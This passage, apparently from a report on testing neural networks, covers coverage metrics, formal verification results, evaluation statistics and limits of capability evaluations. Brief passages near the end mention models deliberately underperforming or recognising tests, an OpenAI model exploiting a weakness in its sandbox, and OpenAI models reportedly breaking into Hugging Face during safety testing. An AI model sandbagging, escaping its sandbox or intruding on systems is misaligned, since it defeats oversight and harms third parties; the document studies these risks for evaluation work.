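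The analogy with MC/DC is imperfect because a condition is either true or false, while a neuron's output also varies in size. In the same toy network, changing the input from (0, 1) to (1, 1.1) switches off the third neuron in the second layer without switching any first-layer neuron on or off. Sun and colleagues therefore added three measures that also count large changes in a neuron's value. Testers using these measures have to define "large", and Sun and colleagues describe their own choices as experimental.

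Researchers generated tests for ten small networks that read handwritten digits. The tests reached sign-sign coverage of 87% to 100%, and between 6% and 19% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. Tests designed for this kind of coverage can therefore expose failures, but that doesn't establish whether a test set with higher coverage exposes more of them.

### One test for every pattern

A still stricter measure requires a test for every pattern of active and inactive neurons. These patterns are a natural way to group inputs because ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the network applies the same linear formula to all inputs that share a pattern.

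A network with *n* on-off neurons has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, which is 64 for the toy network's six neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Sun and colleagues call covering all of them computationally intractable.

Some of these patterns may be impossible. Suppose 300 neurons form a single layer that receives only two numbers. Each neuron switches along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs, and 300 lines cut a plane into at most 45,151 pieces, so at most 45,151 patterns can occur. A small control network may therefore have few enough patterns to test. But the same calculation allows about 10¹⁸ patterns with ten inputs, and with 300 or more inputs it rules out none. Each test has only one pattern, so a million tests can cover at most a million patterns.

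Even testing one input for every activation pattern could miss errors, because the network's answer can change between inputs that share a pattern. If the score for "stop" is 2*x* and the score for "go" is 1, the answer changes at *x* = 0.5 without any neuron switching on or off. Some proof methods also group inputs by pattern, but they check every input in each group instead of just one.

### Do better-covered tests find more failures?

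Early support for coverage measures came from experiments in which adding adversarial examples to an ordinary test set raised coverage. Zenan Li and colleagues object in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space these measures create, while natural examples are very sparse. If so, a search for adversarial examples in newly covered regions will find them, but it would probably also have found them in regions that were already covered.

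Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, varied coverage deliberately. They modified two standard attacks with a term that spreads activity more evenly across neurons, which usually raises neuron coverage. By varying the strength of this term, they generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for six classifiers and two steering networks. They then measured how coverage correlated with the share of images that fooled the network, for each combination of network, attack and threshold, using four thresholds.

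Only two of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. When averaged over the networks, most correlations were close to zero. A tester who knew a test set's coverage could therefore have predicted very little about how many failures the set would expose.

Aiming for coverage also made the tests worse in other ways. Higher coverage usually went with less natural images. In one experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 images of each digit that the network classified correctly and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as 8s. Images of 8s activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so making other digits look like 8s is an easy way to raise coverage. The researchers also examined images from DeepXplore and a similar program, DeepTest. Many were driving scenes that had turned completely white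 but kept their original steering angle as the correct answer.

The experiment's design may exaggerate how much pursuing coverage harms fault finding. Each altered image had to fool the network and activate more neurons while staying close to the original, so pursuing one aim could hinder another. As the weight on coverage rose from zero to its maximum, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. This is better evidence against using coverage as a goal than against measuring it, and Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider coverage useless. They also point out that researchers studying ordinary software have questioned whether code coverage predicts how many defects a test set finds.

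The aviation-style measure did no better in a small experiment on one image classifier. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each. Sets with higher sign-sign coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that fooled the network (correlation −0.54).

### Coverage in language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of errors from the effect of new inputs. They began with 5,000 texts that a language model classified correctly, then added 5,000 slightly altered versions. The alterations left the model's answers correct in one condition and caused errors in the other. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not affect a model's judgement of whether two questions meant the same thing, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did.

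Texts that caused errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more on average than harmless texts, a much smaller difference than expected if coverage responded to failures. For the models that generate text one token at a time, harmless misspellings raised strong activation coverage by 21.8 points and harmful ones by 22.6. Some of these small differences were statistically reliable, but almost all of the increase in coverage came from the texts being new.

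The measures were much better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 varied texts with sets made of slight variants of a few texts, and coverage ranked the sets as expected in 26 of 33 cases. Coverage also usually rose when they replaced half of a single-topic set with texts from another topic. For the model Llama-2, this increased boundary coverage from 33% to 45%. However, *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that many measures are insensitive to this kind of variety and to a test set's ability to find defects.

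A newer measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), is based on how the outputs of a layer's neurons vary together. In Ren and colleagues' tests, it often fell when they added inputs, in one case from 0.180 to 0.162. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticise NLC for this in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, because extra tests should never reduce coverage and the order of the tests should not matter. They also question the ranking of test sets assumed in the original NLC study. Ren and colleagues based their variety experiment on that study's method, so their result of 26 out of 33 may depend partly on the same assumption.

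The language models ranged from 110 million to seven billion parameters, and the newest dates from 2023. Ren and colleagues also averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text. A neuron that responds strongly to one unusual word could therefore appear inactive, which matters when the aim is to find edge cases.

### Using coverage without a pass mark

Coverage can help a tester choose inputs. Someone with 100,000 unlabelled examples and money to label 1,000 could use it to avoid picking near-duplicates. A low score can also be a sign that a test set is missing a whole topic, as the single-topic texts were. Boundary coverage can flag an input that produces activity outside the range seen in training, for a person to review. Harmless misspellings trigger this flag almost as readily as harmful ones, so the network may still handle a flagged input correctly even though it is unfamiliar.

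Coverage can also guide searches for failures. *TensorFuzz* (2018) applied coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. In this method, a program repeatedly alters inputs and keeps those that produce new internal activity for further alteration. Ren and colleagues tried a version of this on language models, starting from 1,000 texts. Random alterations produced 1,589 failures in 10,000 attempts. Guidance from neuron coverage alone raised that to 1,604, and combining three measures raised it to 2,045, 29% more than random alterations. Each method had the same number of attempts but not the same computing time, and measuring coverage takes time that a random search could spend on more attempts.

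Testers need a meaningful coverage target to decide when to stop, but the score depends heavily on the threshold they choose. The same 5,000 original texts from Ren and colleagues covered 97% of Llama-2's neurons at a threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75. In BERT, a smaller model, the texts covered every neuron at the lowest threshold, so no further test could have raised the score.

A coverage score, like a covering array, does not give a failure rate. The rule of three applies to random inputs from the deployment distribution, whatever share of neurons they activate, but not to inputs chosen to maximise coverage. A tester who wants both a varied search for faults and an estimate of the failure rate therefore needs two separate sets of tests.

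## Can mathematical proof cover the cases that tests leave out?

A test shows what a network does with one input, whereas formal verification covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tried. The set can be infinite, and the proof does not depend on how often each input occurs in use.

### Bounding every input at once

Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

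*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), and then *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose someone wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Testing a million values of *x* would still leave the values between them untested. Interval bounds cover every value by passing the whole range of *x* through the network. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2.

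That is true for every *x*, but it does not prove the property. The true maximum of *y* is 1. The interval calculation gives 2 because it ignores the link between the two neurons, which could both output 1 only if *x* were 1 and −1 at the same time. Splitting the range at zero corrects this:

| Range of *x* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
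| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The two halves cover every possible *x*, so *y* never exceeds 1.

In a larger network, each split fixes one neuron as on or off and can double the number of cases. Splitting on 20 neurons can produce about a million cases, on 30 about a billion, and on 300 about 2 × 10⁹⁰, the same number that makes testing every activation pattern infeasible.

Verifiers (programs that search for such proofs) therefore try to split as little as possible. One way is to record how each neuron depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the straight line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two gives

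*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (1 − *x*)/2 = 1

The *x* cancels out, and the bound is exact without any split. But the lines only approximate the neuron's output. At *x* = 0, the first line allows an output of 0.5, while the true output is 0. In a deep network, these errors can build up from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to prove anything, and the verifier has to split.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes between complete and incomplete verifiers. A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into smaller parts until it finds a proof or a counterexample, which can take exponential time. An incomplete verifier uses approximate bounds, which makes it faster, but its results are sometimes inconclusive.

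### Proofs about an aircraft system

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The system's developers had stored the right manoeuvres in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and were considering replacing it with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden neurons. It takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out errors in the situations between them.

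The Reluplex program describes the network and a violation of the property as a set of linear equations and inequalities, plus one ReLU rule per neuron. It then looks for values that satisfy all of them. If none exist, no input can violate the property. During the search, Reluplex initially lets neurons break the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time. Only after repairing the same neuron five times does it split the problem into two cases, with that neuron active or inactive. After Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds on the neurons' values often determined whether each remaining neuron was active or inactive.

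| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
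| If the other aircraft is far above or below and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample found | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Counterexamples for 35 networks, proved for 1 | 23 hours |

The counterexample in the fourth row was a real fault, since the network's output differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the last row were acceptable, and the mistake was in the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the other aircraft is far away.

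Katz and colleagues also proved that small changes to particular inputs would not alter the advice. They could prove this for all pairs of nearby inputs only in small networks. The general proof is harder because it requires comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons, and it cannot be limited to a small region of inputs.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

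*Reluplex* also proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here a solution is an input that violates the property, which a computer can check by running the network once. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

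The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check that condition:

1 − ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*)

This gives 0 if A and B are false and C is true, and 1 otherwise. Any 3-SAT puzzle can be turned into a network with one such neuron per condition and others to reject inputs between 0 and 1. The network can reach a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could solve every such puzzle quickly. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification remains this hard for networks with only one hidden layer and one output.

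These results concern the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) proved that for two special kinds of network, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if everything else, including the number of inputs, stays fixed. Their method divides the input space into regions where the network is linear and checks each region completely. Networks with few inputs have few regions. With two inputs, for example, the input space is a plane, and 300 lines can cut a plane into at most 45,151 pieces.

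### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds like those above with splitting. It settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Almost a third of the problems involve tiny sentence classifiers, and it settled 91% of the rest.

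| Networks | Weights and biases | Property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Variants of a sentence keep its label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 | 186 of 186 |
| Special networks with two inputs | 17,000 to 67 million | The output stays on one side of a given number | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
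| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same | 123 of 200 |

Verifiers have improved rapidly since 2017. Three verifiers settled each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems within about two minutes, including one on which Reluplex had run out of time. Four verifiers solved all 100 problems in a set made from 3-SAT puzzles, so even problems of that kind need not take the worst-case time.

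A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG16, but settled only 62% of the problems about transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. Transformers contain more complicated non-linear steps than ReLU, and a property that covers a large region is harder to prove than one about a single pixel. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed that set, had left out most of the cases with known counterexamples, so the set was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT gave ten wrong verdicts on other sets.

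These percentages also aren't the chance of getting a proof for an ordinary photograph, because the people who propose the problems often leave out the easy ones. Kaulen provides better estimates of that chance for classifiers trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, one network labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the 10,000, the verifier also proved that the label would stay correct if any of the colour values changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For 6.6%, it ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. Each proof covers about 10²¹⁴⁷ pictures.

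At a limit of 8 steps, the two networks tested had proofs for only about 35% of photographs, and they labelled only 57% to 58% correctly even when the photographs were unaltered. Bunzel's most robust network withstood a standard attack at the same limit on 75% of photographs. A better attack could lower the 75% figure but not the 35% figure. Developers who want proofs currently have to accept a much less accurate classifier.

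Such proofs apply only to the photographs in the test set, not to new ones. The share of test photographs that have a proof can be used to estimate the share among new photographs of the same kind, but this estimate needs the same assumptions as any other estimate from a sample.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for the verifier in fourth place, and one for the winner. Some errors occur because most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer running the network rounds at every step. An input very close to the boundary can therefore violate the property in one calculation and satisfy it in the other. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

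### Language models

Proofs about whole language models are still at an early stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to prove that GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, would choose the same next token if the numbers representing the prompt changed slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method found that the token would stay the same in 54% of 50 samples when its error estimates were multiplied by 1.5. Some answers at that setting were wrong. Multiplying by 2 eliminated the errors in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but reduced the share to 40%. These results fall short of a strict proof because the multiplier was determined by experiments.

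A change of 0.002 in a list of numbers usually does not correspond to any change in the words. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a more meaningful set. For each word in a sentence, they enclose the numerical representations of all its synonyms in one region, so that a single proof can cover every combination of synonyms. They used this to check sparse autoencoders and similar interpretability tools, but had to work on one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". GPT-2 itself would often fail such a test. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its next token in 21% of cases, and no verifier can prove that the token stays the same in those cases.

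Covering every possible prompt would be much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model, not inspect its weights, may have to try every token sequence up to the chosen length. The paper concludes that practical proofs need a set of inputs with a structure the verifier can exploit, such as all the strings that fit a certain grammar, but requests to a chatbot do not fit such a grammar.

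### The hypothesis that fell in October 2026

Some claims about how long verification must take rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It held that satisfiability puzzles take exponential time to solve in the worst case, which for 3-SAT with *n* variables means at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed *c* above zero (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). An OpenAI model refuted ETH in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, discovered by a Claude model. In the new algorithms, the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*.

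*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) contains one of the affected results, which concerns deciding whether a ReLU network can ever produce a positive output. For a network with *ℓ* layers, *d* inputs and a description of length *N*, the result ruled out any method whose running time is *N* raised to a power that grows more slowly than (*ℓ* + *d*)². The proof assumed ETH, so it no longer establishes this limit, though the limit may still be correct.

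Verification is still NP-complete, because the proof never depended on ETH. Popular AI notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) that refuting ETH does not establish that P equals NP, and whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time solutions remains open. If they do not, no verifier can be fast on every network. For networks with rounded weights, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a result, also independent of ETH, that checking bit-level properties is PSPACE-hard. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

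In practice the refutation changes nothing for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every possibility until a puzzle has 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could even store such a puzzle. Even a practical version might not help much, because translating a network into a 3-SAT puzzle can add so many variables that the saving disappears. The main lesson may be that people who predict what verifiers will never do should check whether their argument relies on a proved result or on a widely held assumption.

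### Writing the property down

A verifier needs an exact property. For an image classifier and a photograph *x*, one such property is:

for every picture *x*′ in which no colour value differs from *x* by more than *ε*, label(*x*′) = label(*x*)

A computer can work with this statement because it contains only numbers and comparisons. But the statement covers less than people usually want from a classifier, because a network that calls a dog a cat in every permitted version of the photograph still satisfies it.

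Nobody can yet write "the answer is harmless" in this form. Whether an answer does harm depends on what the reader already knows and what they do next, and neither is in the text.

A developer can replace "harmless" with something a computer can calculate, such as "a classifier labels the answer harmless". A proof would then guarantee only that the classifier gives the answer that label, even if the label is wrong.

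The sentence classifiers in the competition show where such a substitute can go wrong. One of them detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. Its developers wrote variants of each question, turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier had to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and some points inside may correspond to sentences with a different meaning, or to no sentence at all. For this classifier and a similar one for medical questions, the winning verifier found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes.

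Some useful rules for a language model are easy to write down, such as "never print this password". Developers can often enforce such a rule without verifying the model. In this case, they could add a short ordinary program that removes the password from every answer, and verify that program with established methods. The program would not stop the model from revealing the password in encoded form or one letter at a time unless the rule also covered those cases.

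### Proofs built from explanations

Verifiers usually don't use what researchers know about a network's parts. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) explores whether an explanation of how a network works can shorten a proof about it, using one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list.

The direct way to prove how accurate such a network is would be to run it on every list, which means about 16.8 million runs if each list contains four numbers from 0 to 63. Suppose researchers find that the attention head picks out the largest number and the rest of the network copies it to the output. A program could then check how much more attention the head gives one number than another for each of the 4,096 pairs, and use the results to calculate how the network handles whole lists. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes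 the general scheme, in which a program takes the network's weights and an explanation of how it works, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

The method includes a rule for combining parts, which descriptions of single neurons lack. Under this method, wrong explanations also lead to a weak guarantee.

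The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "structureless errors", the small effects that an explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst direction. For example, 100 omitted effects of up to 0.1 each could add up to 10. If they were random and independent, their total would typically be no more than about 1. A network whose correct answer leads by 3 points would then almost always be right, but the proof would fail. In larger networks, these errors accumulate over many layers. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, which would make the method practical for more networks but give up the guarantee.

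Another idea is to extract what a network has learned into an ordinary program and use that program instead of the network. The FAR.AI talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a system that studied a network trained to add numbers, wrote a Python program that does the same, and proved the program correct for all numbers. But addition has an obvious specification and a short algorithm. It is unknown how much of what a language model does could be written as a program that people could understand or verifiers could check.

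### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious use of proof. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to show with high confidence that their system is safe, as the makers of other safety-critical systems do. The proposal has three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that world model or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

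For a program that controls a chemical reactor, the world model would describe how temperature and pressure respond to the valves, and the specification would set a maximum pressure. The guarantee would depend on the world model being right. If a proof limits the risk to one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the model omits something important, the overall risk could be as high as about one in 1,000.

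Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this problem is much worse outside such narrow settings. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a verifier to reason from. Even with complete rules, measuring the real world accurately enough for strong guarantees would be very hard. The speaker in another FAR.AI talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimates that specifying which molecules are dangerous to people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

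These objections apply most strongly to a guarantee that an AI system will never cause harm by any route, and much less to proofs about the software around it. Proving that a sandbox blocks every network connection requires a model of the computer but no theory of biology. Such a proof would have been useful against the OpenAI model that found a weakness in its sandbox. The second speaker also favours verified software, but does not see it as a substitute for making AI systems themselves safe. Chip designers already divide the work in a similar way, proving that arithmetic circuits such as Dijkstra's multiplier are correct and running random tests on the chip as a whole.

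### When AI writes the proofs

Formal proofs have long been rare, partly because they take experts so much time. AI is now reducing that time. Both refutations of ETH come with versions written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so readers do not have to trust the model that found it. AI also helps build verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164, and gave no wrong answers in the main track.

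Making proofs easier to produce would help most where someone can already state the property to be proved, as with aircraft controllers, sandboxes and the small programs that filter a model's output. It could also make compact proofs practical for larger networks, if AI agents can produce the detailed explanations those proofs need. But some true properties may have no short proof. If every true property of a ReLU network had one, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

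Lean also does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Szeider checked this for OpenAI's refutation and found that the Lean version correctly states the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound. That check was possible because ETH has an exact definition to compare the statement with. An AI could propose a formal definition of "harmless" and prove that a model satisfies it, but people would still have to judge whether the definition matches what they mean by the word. The engineers in the ACAS Xu study had to judge whether a far simpler property was the right one, and concluded that the 35 networks that violated it were behaving acceptably.

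## What may an evaluator claim after a passed evaluation, and what else is needed?

Nobody can yet define "harmless" precisely enough to prove that a model is harmless, so developers of language models rely mostly on evaluations and must decide how much they can claim after a model passes one. Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Many people would take the phrase to mean much more.

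### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

Imagine a pharmacy chain with a chatbot that answers customers' questions about doses. A failure is an answer that recommends more than the maximum safe dose. In an evaluation, the chatbot answers 3,000 questions without a failure. The chain might then make any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| We saw no failure in 3,000 answers | Accurate records, and a pharmacist who checked every answer |
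| On questions like these, fewer than 1 answer in 700 fails | Also a random sample of questions from a known source, and a calculation that allows for related questions |
| In use, fewer than 1 answer in 700 fails | Also reasons to think that customers ask the same mix of questions, that the chatbot behaves the same way outside tests, and that nobody has changed it |
| The chatbot cannot recommend an excessive dose | A proof that covers every permitted input, or a separate safeguard that blocks every such answer |

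The third claim is easy to confuse with the second because they are worded almost identically, but testing more questions from the same source would not justify the third claim.

No number of passed tests can establish the fourth claim, but the chain might make it true with a small verified program, like the one that removes a password from a model's answers. If the chatbot could only fill in a form with a medicine and a dose, the program could block any dose above the maximum listed in a table, though the guarantee would still depend on the table being right.

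### How many tests each claim needs

Kaur divides the second claim into steps by how strongly the tests support it. Each column shows a failure rate the developer considers unacceptable, and each number is a count of independent tests without a failure. "Odds" means the odds that the model fails at the unacceptable rate rather than at half that rate.

| What the tests support | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
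|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some 95% upper bound on the failure rate | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Any number of tests gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound may be too high to be useful. Ten tests without a failure show only that the rate is below 26%, at 95% confidence.

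A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench supports a tenfold reduction if the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, which Kaur considers a stronger claim than any that developers' reports currently make. A developer who reports only "no harmful outputs" is then claiming too little. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 10,000, the same report is misleading, because the result supports only an upper bound of 1 in 174 on the failure rate.

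Published results often lack the information readers need to work out the right claim for themselves. In Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI developers, only one result came with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests, and none came with the information needed to account for related prompts.

Kaur therefore proposes a reporting template with 22 entries. A shortened version for the pharmacy chatbot might look like this:

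| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of harm | Recommending more than the maximum safe dose to a customer who asks in good faith |
| Source of the questions | Last year's telephone enquiries |
| Unit of testing | One question, answered once |
| Tests and failures | 3,000 and 0 |
| Related questions | Ten on each of 300 medicines, with a correlation of at most 0.1, judging by an earlier version that failed more often |
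| Upper bound if all questions were independent | 0.10%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Upper bound allowing for related questions | 0.14%, or 1 in 700 |
| Unacceptable failure rate, set before the tests | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| Chance of a clean result at that rate | 1.5% |
| Fall in the odds of that rate | 8-fold |
| Strongest claim in Kaur's table | False certification is below 5% |
| Not covered | Deliberate attacks, and medicines launched this year |

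If the questions had all been independent, the odds would have fallen 20-fold, and the chain could have claimed a tenfold reduction. To claim it now, the chain would need another 290 clean answers, covering 29 more medicines.

Kaur also wants developers to specify the types of harm, the failure rates and the decision rule before they run the tests. Otherwise they can choose whichever rate suits the result. The pharmacy chain could turn its 8-fold reduction into a 23-fold one without asking another question, by changing its unacceptable rate from 0.2% to 0.3% after the tests.

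### Can tests show that a model is unable to do something?

Developers also want to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as planning a major cyberattack. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, argue that evaluations cannot support this claim. They say evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capability but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more training.

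Their main example is a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 5% of cases. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when allowed several. Anyone who had treated the original 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of 20.

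Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing can work better against misuse, because evaluators only need to find everything an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. Evaluators may have an advantage over attackers if they can fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) or use a version without safety training. They lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights.

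Such an advantage helps much less if the model itself is the danger. An autonomous model might use abilities that no human evaluator thought of, or do badly in tests on purpose. Putting a model in a situation where it seems able to misbehave unnoticed can reveal bad behaviour, but good behaviour there might only mean that the model recognised the test.

Their companion paper turns these objections into a list of requirements. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, say that a developer who argues from failed test tasks to safety is making at least three assumptions:

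- The evaluators have thought of every important way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks cannot do the dangerous task by another route.
- The evaluators got the best performance out of the model that matters for the risk.

Developers who also make predictions about their next model need further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear well before a dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, to have outside experts review them, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

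### Arguing from a margin

A developer can reply that complete coverage is unnecessary if the abilities a model has shown fall far enough short of dangerous ones. Suppose a model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert an hour but none that take a day, while the attack that worries the developer would take an expert about 1,000 hours. Even if better tools let the model complete ten-hour tasks, it would still be far from capable of the attack. The developer needs to know only that the tests are very unlikely to have underestimated the model's limit by a factor of 1,000, not exactly what that limit is.

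This argument is good when the margin is wide and the scale is meaningful. A low percentage on a single test provides no such margin, as the jump from 5% to 100% shows. The argument also assumes that longer tasks need more of the same ability, but the model might find a shortcut that no human expert would take. Barnett and Thiergart discuss a related idea that developers call a safety buffer, the gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous ability. They object that the gap may be smaller than expected, or that a single training improvement may produce the warning signs and the ability at once.

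Since 2024, margins have narrowed as models have improved. In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Fable 5.1 in automated AI research as low, partly because the model was still "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 relied partly on the fact that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development work. By November, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the independent evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR and Anthropic may measure the speed-up differently, but an estimate of 1.9 leaves almost no margin below a limit of 2.

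Evaluators have also become more hesitant in their conclusions. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on such reports, disagreed with Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for this risk.

Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model could do harm before anyone finishes evaluating it. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. A decision about public release comes too late to prevent harm during testing.

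### Combining evidence in a safety case

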